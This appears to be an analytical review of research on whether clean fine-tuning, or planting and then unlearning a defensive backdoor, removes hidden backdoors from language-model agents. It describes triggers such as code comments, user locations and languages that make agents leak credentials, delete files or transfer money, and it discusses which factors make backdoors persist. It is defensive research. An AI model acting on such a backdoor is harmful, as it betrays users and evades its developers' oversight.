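An obvious reading is that clean training erodes a backdoor only when the data is new, and there is a plausible mechanism for this. By the end of the first continuation, the model had been trained on the same 5,000 trajectories almost ten times. It presumably assigned a high probability to most of the actions in them, which left little error to correct, so the updates changed the weights less. Unfamiliar trajectories produce larger errors and therefore larger changes, some of which may disturb the backdoor.

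The experiment does not isolate the effect of new data, though, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. The two copies trained for different lengths of time, 800 updates against 3,100. This matters less, because the first continuation also lasted 3,100 updates and removed only three points. The more serious problem is that the agent succeeded in all the original trajectories and failed in all the new ones. Failed runs may contain different commands, more errors and more aimless exploration. Perhaps the backdoor faded because the model learned to act differently, and successful trajectories from new tasks would have weakened it less. A fair comparison would train both copies for equally long on successful trajectories, one on the original tasks and the other on new ones.

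The 2% figure is also less useful to developers because the clean training used failed runs. Developers normally discard these, since a model trained on them may learn to imitate the failures. Zhan and colleagues do not show that the model could still do its job after thousands of updates on failed runs. If it could not, no developer who wanted a working agent would use this training, even though it removed most of the backdoor.

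### Erosion in image classifiers and other language models

Researchers hoped that ordinary fine-tuning would remove backdoors before language-model agents existed. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that it does so in image classifiers. Zhan and colleagues cite the paper among work on language models, but all its experiments used images.

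Sha and colleagues tested a backdoored encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the user trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, but 12.7% of the time when the user also updated the encoder for a single pass through the data. The task had ten classes, so about a tenth of images might land in the attacker's chosen class by chance, and very little of the backdoor can have remained. In another experiment, the user adapted a complete classifier to a new dataset. Over 100 passes, the success rate of a simple backdoor triggered by a visible patch fell from 94.5% to 22.1%.

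Ordinary fine-tuning was much worse at removing backdoors when the user trained on a clean copy of the data that the backdoored model had originally learned from. A backdoor whose trigger was blended into the picture still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 passes through the data. The result depended heavily on the learning rate. At a low rate, the backdoors remained after 100 passes. At ten times that rate, they gradually faded, and at a thousand times that rate, they disappeared within one pass, but accuracy on normal images also fell. Sha and colleagues then designed a schedule that alternates between high and low rates, which cut the blended backdoor's success rate to about 8%. A developer would adopt that schedule to remove backdoors, so its success is little evidence of what ordinary adaptation does to them.

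Later work on images was less optimistic than the title of Sha and colleagues' paper. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes studies that found conventional fine-tuning largely ineffective, including one in which it barely changed the magnitude of the weights. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), fine-tuning on all the available clean data did not remove three of four backdoors, but moving the weights further from their starting values helped. This fits what Zhan and colleagues saw when they kept repeating the same trajectories. Clean training may have to change a model considerably before it affects a backdoor, and data that the model has already learned may not change it enough.

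Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even when the data is familiar to the model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in three small language models by poisoning a dataset of film-review sentiment, then fine-tuned the models on the clean version of the same dataset. The effect varied widely between models. Attack success fell from 100% to 70% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 87% to 4% in one with 1 billion, and from 46% to zero in one with 1.5 billion. Cui and colleagues attribute the declines to dilution. When the trigger is absent from the training data, the clean task alone determines the updates, which can overwrite the learned link between trigger and response.

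Much longer clean training nearly removed a backdoor from a chat model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger phrase made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They trained it on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so the backdoor nearly disappeared without direct correction. Zhan and colleagues' developer had only one-twentieth as many distinct examples, although an agent's trajectory is much longer than a single instruction and its answer.

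Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken more slowly when they continued a model's pretraining, its original training on general text. Their backdoor made Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, switch from English to German. Attack success was nearly perfect at the start and declined over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. The rate of decline varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they had only three cases and drew no conclusion about the cause.

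In a separate run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. If the first 100 steps remove 20 points, the next 20 points take another 900 steps, and the 20 after that take another 9,000. A backdoor that fades this way can lose much of its effect early and still take very long to disappear.

Souly and colleagues also sharply reduced attack success with very little data, bringing it below 30% by training a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English. But these examples oppose what the backdoor does. A developer who didn't know that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German would have no reason to collect them, so the result doesn't apply to clean fine-tuning as the term is used for agents here. Souly and colleagues leave open how well backdoors from pretraining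 would survive the full training that a company gives a commercial model.

### A working residue and a downward trend

Someone who holds that backdoors persist can accept all of these numbers and reply that a weakened backdoor still works. After Zhan and colleagues' full pipeline, the 7B agent still sent the credentials file in 20 of 100 triggered cases. The attacker needs only one successful upload to get the file, and one who can leave the comment in many repositories does not need it to work every time. The developer would have seen task success more than double, from 4.3% to 9.0%, and would have had no reason to worry.

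Defenders of clean training can answer that the backdoor was still weakening after 3,000 updates. Attack success dropped steeply in all three models, and further training on unused trajectories reduced it to 2% in the 7B model. Souly and colleagues got close to zero with more clean data. Many companies train for much longer than an academic team can afford to, so their agents might retain even less of an inherited backdoor than these models did.

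Supervised training on clean data does weaken the backdoor, but the evidence doesn't establish that an ordinary developer would get it down to 2%. The decline nearly stopped at 16% when training repeated the original trajectories, and the further drop to 2% comes from a single run trained on failed attempts. Companies that train heavily also use reinforcement learning for much of that training. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Boisvert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on clean tasks weakened the backdoor further, although neither tested it at anything like commercial scale.

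Agent backdoors also vary in how well they survive clean fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) applied further fine-tuning to a broad range of ordinary agent backdoors and found that some were erased, some partially survived and some persisted in full. Zhan and colleagues studied one trigger, one target action and one scaffold, and a different backdoor might have left a residue of zero or of 90%.

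A developer also cannot tell where on the curve a particular agent is, because measuring attack success requires the trigger, which the developer does not have. In the longer runs, Zhan and colleagues tested the 7B model 70 times as its attack success fell from 20% to 2%, and it never issued the upload command without the trigger.

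## The case that a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting and unlearning another

A developer who suspects that a model has a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can plant a second, defensive backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away. If both backdoors rely on the same mechanism inside the network, unlearning the defensive one may also disable the attacker's. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this on tool-using agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Planting the defensive backdoor erased the original in 56 of the 100 experiments where the planting worked, and they report that unlearning the defensive one then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained.

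This method differs from ordinary clean fine-tuning because the developer has to suspect the model, deliberately train it to misbehave, and then train it on examples designed to correct that behavior. The results are mainly evidence of what a defender can do, and weaker evidence of what happens when an unsuspecting developer adapts a model to a new job.

### Earlier work on text models

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed the procedure for models that produce text in *Backdoor Collapse*. In one of their examples, an attacker has trained a model to begin its answer with "Aha" whenever the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Lin's team trained the model to answer two new trigger phrases with a neutral "What can I say". When they plotted the model's internal states at its last layer, inputs with the attacker's trigger lay close to inputs with the new ones. They attribute this to the new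 reply overwriting the old one, so that the attacker's trigger also starts to produce the defender's reply. They strengthen the effect with an extra training term that pulls the internal states of the two planted triggers together.

The next stage corrects the reply by minimising

L = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[ℓ(f(x′), y)],

where x is an ordinary input, y is its correct answer, x′ is an input that contains one of the defender's triggers, and ℓ measures the model's error. Clean fine-tuning has only the first term. The second adds examples of a trigger followed by correct behaviour, although the trigger is not the attacker's.

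Lin and colleagues compared the procedure with clean fine-tuning on models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over triggers of one word, one phrase and one paragraph.

| Model | Before defence | After clean fine-tuning | After planting and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
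| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 |

The average for Mistral combines very different results. Clean fine-tuning cut attack success to 1.6% for the one-word trigger but left it at 100% for the paragraph trigger. Lin and colleagues also tested an older kind of defensive backdoor, proposed by Wei and colleagues in 2024, which left average attack success between 18% and 40%.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant the triggers earlier. Their defender adds four defensive triggers to a possibly poisoned dataset before training on it. Each trigger is a two-letter string paired with a meaningless series of words. A short second stage then uses 128 clean examples to train the model to answer normally when a prompt contains one of these strings. For attacks meant to make Qwen3-8B abusive, the success rate without a defence was between 49% and 88%, depending on the attacker's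 trigger. The procedure reduced it to 0.5% or less, while fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone left it between 7% and 80%. The comparison favours the new method, because it also changed the main training on 52,000 examples, while the alternative used only the 128 clean ones.

Planting more defensive triggers can make the defense worse. On a smaller Qwen model, Kim and Lee held attack success to 0.5% or less with four triggers, but with six it was between 39% and 97%. They suspect that a model trained on too many triggers learns to respond oddly to anything odd in a prompt. This is a problem for a defender who does not know what the attacker's trigger looks like and wants to plant every kind.

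Some evidence suggests that the attacker's and defender's triggers share a mechanism. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifts the model's last-layer state and found far more overlap between the shifts than random directions would produce. But when they replaced the attacker's rare word with a harmless nonsense word, the resulting shift overlapped with the attacker's about as much as the defensive triggers' shifts did. For simple inserted triggers, the overlap may therefore show only that any strange insertion disturbs the model in a similar way. The evidence is stronger for triggers that consist of a particular sentence structure or writing style, because harmless paraphrases overlapped less with the attacker's shift than the defensive triggers did.

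### The agent experiments

Huang and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-8B, in one simulated environment, described in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The agent has tools for email, banking, files and calendars and must carry out a user's request. The environment was built to test defences against prompt injection, so it also includes harmful tasks that an attacker might want done. Huang's team turned seven of these into target actions: deleting a directory of login keys, deleting a file from a shared drive, leaking a file, creating a calendar event, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. A program checks the simulated accounts after each run to see whether the action took place.

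The triggers are three cities given as the user's location, one range of network addresses, four languages in which the user may write, and a formal, bureaucratic register. A customer could activate most of them just by living in one of the cities or writing in French. The location and address appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before the request. None of the triggers appears in a web page or a tool's output, so the study does not cover the placement that Zhan and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues used.

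Each backdoor links one trigger to one action, and most combinations worked nearly every time with a false trigger rate of zero. Huang and colleagues planted the original backdoor first and then trained the same model on the defensive one. They left out pairs that shared a trigger or an action, because a defender is assumed not to know either. The defensive backdoor's action came from the same list of seven harmful actions, which made it easy to detect in the tests, but a real defender would choose a harmless one.

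The agents also learned to announce the trigger before acting on it. For example, an agent with a language backdoor writes "Language trigger detected!" and then carries out the harmful task. As with BadAgent, anyone reading the log would notice. The experiments can use the announcement to measure recognition separately from action. Recognition is the share of triggered cases in which the agent writes the phrase, and action is the share in which it performs the target action.

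### What planting the second backdoor did to the first

The table shows the 115 experiments before any unlearning. Numerical cut-offs on attack success and recognition separate the outcomes.

| Outcome | Response to the original trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The agent almost never takes the original action and usually no longer announces the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | The agent still announces the trigger but almost never takes the original action; it may take the new one instead | 19 |
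| Partial | The agent takes the original action less often | 10 |
| Persistent | The agent still takes the original action in most cases | 15 |
| Planting failed | The defensive backdoor did not take hold, so the experiment says nothing about the original | 15 |

The 56% erasure rate in the paper's summary excludes the 15 experiments in which planting the defensive trigger failed. Over all 115 experiments, the rate is 49%. Excluding the failures is reasonable because a defender can test the defensive trigger, see that the planting failed and try again. Planting succeeded in the other 100 experiments, and 44 of these did not count as erasures. The original action still occurred at more than a marginal rate in only 25 of those 44.

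In one of the rerouted pairs, the original backdoor made the agent leak a file when the user wrote in Chinese. Huang and colleagues then planted a defensive backdoor that made it transfer money when the user wrote in Japanese. In a complete takeover, a request in Chinese causes the transfer instead of the leak, even though the defender never trained the agent on a Chinese trigger.

The announcement suggests how this can happen. Because the agent writes the phrase before it acts, the probability of an action splits into two parts:

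P(action | trigger) = P(phrase | trigger) × P(action | trigger, phrase).

Both language backdoors use the same phrase. The second round of training teaches the agent to follow that phrase with a money transfer, but may not remove its older habit of writing the phrase in response to Chinese. If so, Chinese text would still lead the agent to write the phrase and then make the transfer. Huang and colleagues give a similar interpretation, in which the second backdoor overwrites a shared link between recognizing a trigger and carrying out the task.

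Most of the 19 cases labelled as rerouted were not complete takeovers. The original trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of them, 6 of the 10 pairs whose triggers were of the same type and 2 of the 9 whose triggers were of different types. In many of the others, the agent announced the old trigger and then seldom took either action. In some pairs counted as erased, the agent no longer announced the old trigger, but that trigger still set off the new action. A defender who stopped after planting could therefore leave the attacker with a working trigger for whatever action the defender had chosen.

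When both triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor was always erased or rerouted. Huang and colleagues found no other clear regularity. Neither the type of action nor the choice between updating all the weights and training an adapter predicted the outcome. But only location and language had more than one trigger, so the same-type pattern rests on those two types. Triggers of the same type also shared an announcement, so the experiments cannot show whether a defensive trigger has to resemble the attacker's or whether the shared phrase caused the effect. An attacker's backdoor would normally have no such phrase.

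The trajectories used for the original backdoor also mattered. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent cases, in which attack success had stayed between 54% and 77%, and replanted the original backdoor using trajectories from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. Because they had picked extreme cases and evaluated each only once, some of them would probably have looked less persistent on a second attempt anyway.

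### What unlearning added

In the second step, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to behave properly when the defensive trigger was present. In one version of this training, the agent learned to complete the user's task as if the trigger were not there. In the other, it learned to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then complete the task. The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and in 14 of 18 with the second. With so few runs, the gap between the versions could easily be due to chance.

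These figures do not isolate the effect of unlearning. According to the paper, the runs lean towards cases in which the original backdoor had not persisted through the planting step, and a backdoor already at zero before unlearning still counts as a success. The 15 persistent cases are the hardest test of unlearning, but the runs include few of them and so give little evidence of how often it would succeed there.

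Unlearning did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. The unmodified Qwen3-8B completed between 50% and 69% of user tasks, depending on the kind of task, and the treated models generally stayed in that range. The version that ignores the trigger lowered completion by about four percentage points. Planting a backdoor is riskier. At the learning rate that Huang and colleagues used for most of the study, two backdoors reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks to between 0% and 4%, although higher and lower rates did far less damage.

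A defender can test whether the defensive backdoor is gone, but the result is a poor guide to whether the original backdoor is gone too. The defensive backdoor's attack success rate was zero in 37 of the 40 runs and at most 2% in the other three. All 40 runs would therefore have looked successful to the defender, including the five in which the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time.

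### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four into the same model, then planted an unrelated defensive backdoor. Across 78 combinations of an original backdoor and a defensive one, the defensive one erased the original in 28 (36%), compared with 56% when the model had only one original backdoor. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or partial. The same defensive training could also erase one backdoor in a model and leave another in place.

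Huang and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted together reinforce one another. The difference is fairly large, but the 78 combinations are not independent, because up to four come from the same trained model.

Unlearning still suppressed most of these backdoors. When the team unlearned only the defensive backdoor, the attack success rate of the original backdoors fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. They then gave the defender one of the attacker's real triggers, which a company might have after tracing an incident to its cause. They unlearned that backdoor directly, without planting a defensive one, and tested the others in the same model. The attack success rate was below 5% in 52 of 60 tests.

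| Backdoors in the model | Models | Others cleared when one was unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |

This is cleaner evidence of a side effect than the main unlearning result, because planting a defensive backdoor could not have removed the others beforehand. It may not carry over fully to the original problem, because backdoors that a model learned together from data of the same form may share more of their mechanism than an attacker's backdoor shares with one that a defender adds later.

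Unlearning the network-address backdoor did the least to remove the other backdoors. In one model, a French-language backdoor that transferred money still worked every time afterwards. A company that finds and removes one backdoor therefore cannot assume that it has removed the rest.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

An agent can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. The most direct evidence comes from the version of unlearning in which the agent declines the action. In all three models that Huang and colleagues checked, the agent announced the defensive trigger every time and never took the harmful action. The agent was trained on examples of exactly this behaviour, so the result does not show that recognition tends to outlast the action without such training.

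The rerouted cases are better evidence on that point, because the agent usually still announced the attacker's trigger, which appeared nowhere in the defender's data, even though it almost never took the original action. The attack success rate can therefore be low while the agent's response to the trigger remains intact. That response is harmless if no action follows it, but the takeovers show that later training can attach a new action to it.

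Huang and colleagues also looked for recognition inside the model with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the model's state at that point. The lens translates this vector into words that it disposes the model to produce. For a vector h at layer ℓ, it calculates

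lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

J describes how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the vector at the last layer, averaged over many texts and positions. The norm function rescales the last-layer vector, W converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough description of the model's state before it has written anything.

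In the published example, a backdoor makes the agent transfer money when the user connects from a certain range of network addresses. Words related to this trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 as the agent began its answer. Huang and colleagues then planted a defensive backdoor with a different trigger, the formal register, and trained the model to unlearn it. Afterwards, the agent behaved normally when it encountered the original trigger, and words from its normal answer dominated the last layers. Some words related to the original trigger remained among the ten highest-scoring, and the paper describes these as traces of awareness that outlast the behaviour.

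The example does not show that the treated agent still recognises the trigger, because words related to the trigger were also prominent when the backdoored model received a harmless address. In that case, the normal answer took over only at the last layer. A more cautious reading is that some general tendency towards trigger-related words survived the treatment.

The way Huang and colleagues built their lens adds to the doubt. They averaged across 64 to 160 examples from their own training data, about half of them poisoned. A lens built on text full of trigger announcements may find such words more readily. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 varied texts, and they consider broad averaging essential for separating a model's general disposition from what it happens to say in one context. They call even the original lens an imperfect tool.

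Huang and colleagues separately compared the weights that changed most when they planted each backdoor. Across eight pairs, the original and defensive backdoors shared at most 0.4% of their 1,000 most-changed weights, and the overlap did not clearly distinguish cases where the original backdoor was erased from cases where it persisted. They treat this result as preliminary, but it gives little support to the idea that the defender erases a backdoor by overwriting the weights the attacker changed most.

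### The missing comparison with clean data

The agent study has no experiment that gives a backdoored model only clean training. It includes a model fine-tuned only on harmless trajectories, which was meant to show how fine-tuning affects ordinary work, but that model started from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, so it never had a backdoor.

This leaves open how much the defensive backdoor contributed. Half the data in the planting step consisted of ordinary trajectories. If the step's dataset was the same size as the one for the original backdoor, it took roughly 1,700 to 2,000 updates, each on two trajectories. Zhan and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor without a defensive trigger, using 3,000 updates on larger batches of clean data. Some of the 56 erasures might therefore have happened under clean fine-tuning too. To find out, Huang and colleagues would need to train copies of the same backdoored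 models on an equal amount of harmless data and compare the outcomes. The work on text models includes such comparisons, and planting and unlearning did much better than training on harmless data, but those models answered prompts without using tools.

It is also uncertain how well the procedure would work on other agents. Huang and colleagues say the most important next step is to test it outside AgentDyn, and they have not tried larger models or different architectures. Their original and defensive backdoors were also unusually alike. Both came from the same benchmark and made the agent announce the trigger in the same way before carrying out a separate harmful task. If an attacker built a backdoor from other data, with no announcement, the two backdoors might share much less mechanism for the defender to unlearn.

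## What makes one backdoor survive and another fade

Clean training barely changed the backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted in 2024, but it cut attack success by 80 points or more in the agents that Zhan and colleagues trained in 2026. The two teams used different models, triggers, data and training settings, so both results can be correct. Several of these differences are possible explanations for the gap, but some fit the evidence better than others.

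### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments. The entry for Huang and colleagues describes their planting of a defensive backdoor, because they never fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data alone. The update counts are estimates based on the amount of data, the batch size and the number of passes, except for the 3,000 updates in the study by Zhan and colleagues.

| Study | Model | How the backdoor was planted | Later data and updates | Weights trained later | Closeness to the attacked task | Attack success before and after |
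|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and 13B | QLoRA adapters | Roughly 60 or 108 trajectories; updates not reported | QLoRA adapters | Same task, same dataset | 92–100%, then 90–100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-bench | Qwen-2.5-3B and 7B | All weights | 1,000–5,000 examples, 70 of them from the airline; about 60–310 updates | All weights | Neighbouring task, mostly general tool use | 55% (3B) and 98% (7B), then above 90% |
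| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-bench with adapters | Qwen-2.5-7B | All weights | 500 or 1,000 examples, 70 of them from the airline; three passes | Rank-8 LoRA adapters | Neighbouring task, mostly general tool use | 98%, then 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | Thousands of single steps; up to about 700 updates | All weights | Same kind of task, same dataset | 100%, then near 100% |
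| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen coding models, 3B, 7B and 30B | All weights | 5,000 trajectories; 3,000 updates | Not stated, apparently all | Same kind of task, new cases | 100%, then 7–20% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | All weights or LoRA adapters | Roughly 860–980 ordinary trajectories and as many with the defensive trigger; about 1,700–2,000 updates | All weights or LoRA adapters | Same benchmark | Nearly 100%, then erased in 56 of 100 cases and persistent in 15 |

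No study has taken one backdoored model and varied these conditions one at a time. Wang and colleagues varied which layers the developer trained, and Boisvert and colleagues varied the number of general tool-use examples, but most of the differences in the table involve other conditions. The two τ-bench rows don't isolate the effect of using adapters instead of full fine-tuning, because the adapter runs also used ten times the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of two.

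The choice of model probably explains little of the difference in persistence. Three of the teams tested models with about 7 billion parameters. Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both tested a 7B model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but one model kept its backdoor almost intact while the other lost most of it.

The triggers differ more, since Zhan and colleagues placed a short comment at a random line of code, while the WebArena trigger is a fixed passage of about a thousand words. A long, fixed passage changes far more of what the model reads, which might help the model link the passage more firmly to the target action. Nobody has tested this by planting the same target action with a short trigger and a long one.

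### How far later training could move the weights

The amount of training differs enormously between the studies. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, and ranking the experiments by this measure gives a suggestive order. Wang and colleagues reported neither number, so their experiments are not in the ranking.

| Experiment | Highest learning rate | Updates | Product | Result |
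|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, all weights | 0.000001 | 60–310 | 0.00006–0.0003 | Backdoor almost intact |
| WebArena | 0.00001–0.00002 | Up to 700 | Up to 0.007–0.014 | Backdoor almost intact |
| Defensive backdoor | 0.00003 | 1,700–2,000 | 0.05–0.06 | Mixed |
| Coding agents | 0.00005 | 3,000 | 0.15 | Mostly faded |

By this measure, the clean training in the coding study could move the weights nearly 500 times as far as the heaviest τ-bench run and more than ten times as far as the WebArena run. The real gap with WebArena may be wider, because the learning rate stayed constant in the coding study but fell during the WebArena runs.

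The experiments also differ in how heavy the clean training was relative to the training that planted the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether light clean training removes a heavily trained behaviour. In their τ-bench experiment, the planting used ten times the learning rate of the clean stage. If it ran for its full five passes, the clean stage could move the weights at most about one-eighteenth as far as the planting did. Zhan and colleagues tested clean training heavier than the attacker's own, giving their coding agents three times as many clean updates as planting updates, at the highest learning rate the attacker had used.

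The product is a crude guide because updates that point in different directions partly cancel out, and because batch sizes ranged from 2 examples in the defensive-backdoor study to 128 in WebArena. But the large difference in training is a simpler explanation of the gap than any change in backdoors themselves between 2024 and 2026.

### Adapters and familiar data

Adapters alone do not seem to decide whether a backdoor survives. Wang and colleagues used them and Zhan and colleagues apparently did not, which makes adapters an obvious possible explanation for their different results. But in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, backdoors survived both adapter training and full fine-tuning, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the choice between the two did not predict the outcome. An adapter trained for 3,000 updates on new data might still leave more of a backdoor behind than full fine-tuning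 would.

Backdoors also did not fade more when the clean data was closer to the attacked task. The shell, shopping and WebArena agents had the closest data and lost almost no attack success, though that data was probably already familiar to them.

The coding study is the only clean-training experiment in the table that combined closely related data, unfamiliar tasks and many updates. Any one of the three, or all of them together, could have caused the drop in attack success.

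### The same training with different outcomes

Huang and colleagues used nearly the same training schedule for all their defensive backdoors, yet some original backdoors vanished and others remained active, so the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of target action did not explain the difference.

The replanting experiment comes closest to testing a single factor. Changing the teacher model from Kimi-K2.5 to Qwen3.7-Max let the defensive backdoor erase four of five durable backdoors. Before the defensive training, both versions of each backdoor had performed the target action and announced the trigger in every triggered case, so the usual measurements could not have shown which version would last.

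Huang and colleagues conclude that durability tends to depend on the form of the teacher's trajectories rather than on whether the model has learned the link. Qwen3-8B may have needed smaller weight changes to imitate another Qwen model, leaving a backdoor that was easier to disturb, but they did not test this.

Backdoors with the same 100% attack success rate can differ in how well they survive clean fine-tuning. The rate records only whether the agent performed the target action, while training changes the probability of that action. Zhan and colleagues analyze how one clean update changes this probability.

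### What one clean update does to the backdoor

Let x be an input that contains the trigger and a\* the target action. The backdoor loss is

B(θ) = −E log π(a\* | x),

where θ stands for all the model's weights, and the average runs over triggered inputs. The loss is near zero when the model is almost certain to produce the target action. It is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.69 at a probability of one half. A developer who wants the backdoor gone wants this loss to rise, but cannot calculate it without knowing the trigger and the target action.

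The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the gradient of the backdoor loss b and the gradient of the developer's clean loss c. A plain training step of size η moves the weights against the clean gradient:

θ′ = θ − ηc.

For a small step, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

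B(θ′) ≈ B(θ) − η(b · c).

The inner product b · c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If raising a weight would increase both losses, the clean step lowers that weight, which also reduces the backdoor loss and reinforces the backdoor. If raising the weight would increase one loss and reduce the other, the clean step weakens the backdoor. The inner product gives the net effect over all the weights that the developer trains. Frozen weights drop out of the sum, so training an adapter can change the result even when the data is the same.

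In this calculation, if the two gradients were at right angles, their inner product would be zero and a small clean step would not change the backdoor. Because ordinary and triggered behaviour share weights, the inner product need not be zero, and clean training can either weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues define two quantities from this formula. Backdoor strength is

S = −log(B + ε),

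where ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. A higher value means that the model gives the target action a higher probability before clean training starts. Gradient compatibility is

C = (b · c) / ‖b‖,

where ‖b‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. C is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the direction of the backdoor gradient. The expected change in the backdoor loss after one step is then −η‖b‖C. Positive compatibility means that the first clean steps reinforce the backdoor, and negative compatibility means that they weaken it.

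All three coding models had negative compatibility when the attacker handed them over, measured on clean trajectories separate from the developer's:

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Of the three models, the 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most attack success. This agrees with the theory, but three models are too few to test it.

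The way attackers plant backdoors suggests that compatibility will be negative. An attacker usually trains on triggered and ordinary examples together. If that training continued until the model could not improve on either set without getting worse on the other, the two gradients would be equal and opposite. Their inner product would then be negative, and further training on ordinary examples alone would weaken the backdoor. Real training stops before this point, and the developer's data differs from the attacker's, so a negative value is likely but not guaranteed.

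### A worked example

Take an invented case in which the backdoor gradient has length 2, the learning rate is 0.05 and compatibility is −0.08. One clean step changes the backdoor loss by

−0.05 × 2 × (−0.08) = 0.008.

Suppose the loss starts at 0.01, so the target action has a probability of about 0.99. If every step had the same effect, 100 steps would add 0.8, raising the loss to 0.81 and lowering the probability to e^(−0.81), or about 0.44.

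The attack success rate could stay at 100% for much of the decline in the malicious command's probability. In the coding tests, the attack failed only once another output became more probable than that command. Two backdoors can therefore both succeed every time at the start and lose probability at similar rates, yet the weaker one may fail much earlier because its command was less probable to begin with.

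The effect would change over 100 steps. When a model is almost certain of an action, small changes to its weights barely alter the loss, so the backdoor gradient tends to be small. It grows as the action's probability falls. For a single choice between tokens, the gradient with respect to the target token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.56 when p is 0.44. The backdoor could therefore erode slowly at first and then faster.

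Other changes counteract erosion. The clean gradient shrinks as the model learns the developer's data, which fits the levelling-off at 16% in the longer coding runs. The clean gradient also varies somewhat between batches, and both gradients change direction as the weights change. Compatibility can therefore drift towards zero or change sign, so its starting value does not determine how much of the backdoor remains.

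The formula also treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only close to the starting point. It assumes plain gradient steps, which developers rarely use. AdamW, the optimiser used to plant these backdoors, rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, so the weights do not necessarily move along −c. Zhan and colleagues present their analysis as a local approximation and do not claim that it predicts a whole training run or the effects of reinforcement learning.

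### Varying strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues tested whether strength and compatibility matter over many updates. They made a range of variants from a single backdoored model and measured both quantities for each one. They then gave every variant the same clean training at least twice and averaged the results.

In one comparison, compatibility stayed between −0.009 and 0.008 while strength varied. The weakest variants retained 23% attack success after clean training, and the strongest retained up to 95%. The developer's training was the same throughout, so differences in the starting model alone produced results close to either side of the dispute.

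When strength stayed within a narrow band, either 12.8 to 13.0 or 14.5 to 14.8, attack success after clean training generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

An ordinary attack test would not reveal these differences in strength. Strength is a logarithm, so each one-point increase divides the loss by about 2.7. A strength of 13 corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.000002, and 14.5 to about 0.0000005. In both cases the model is practically certain to produce the target action. A report that a backdoor "worked 100% of the time" before clean training therefore gives little information about how long it will last.

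The controls in these comparisons are imperfect. Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so a change meant to alter one can also alter the other, or some unmeasured third property. Even the narrow band of compatibility runs from slightly negative, where the first clean steps should weaken the backdoor a little, to slightly positive, where they should reinforce it. A variant's position within the band could have contributed to its survival.

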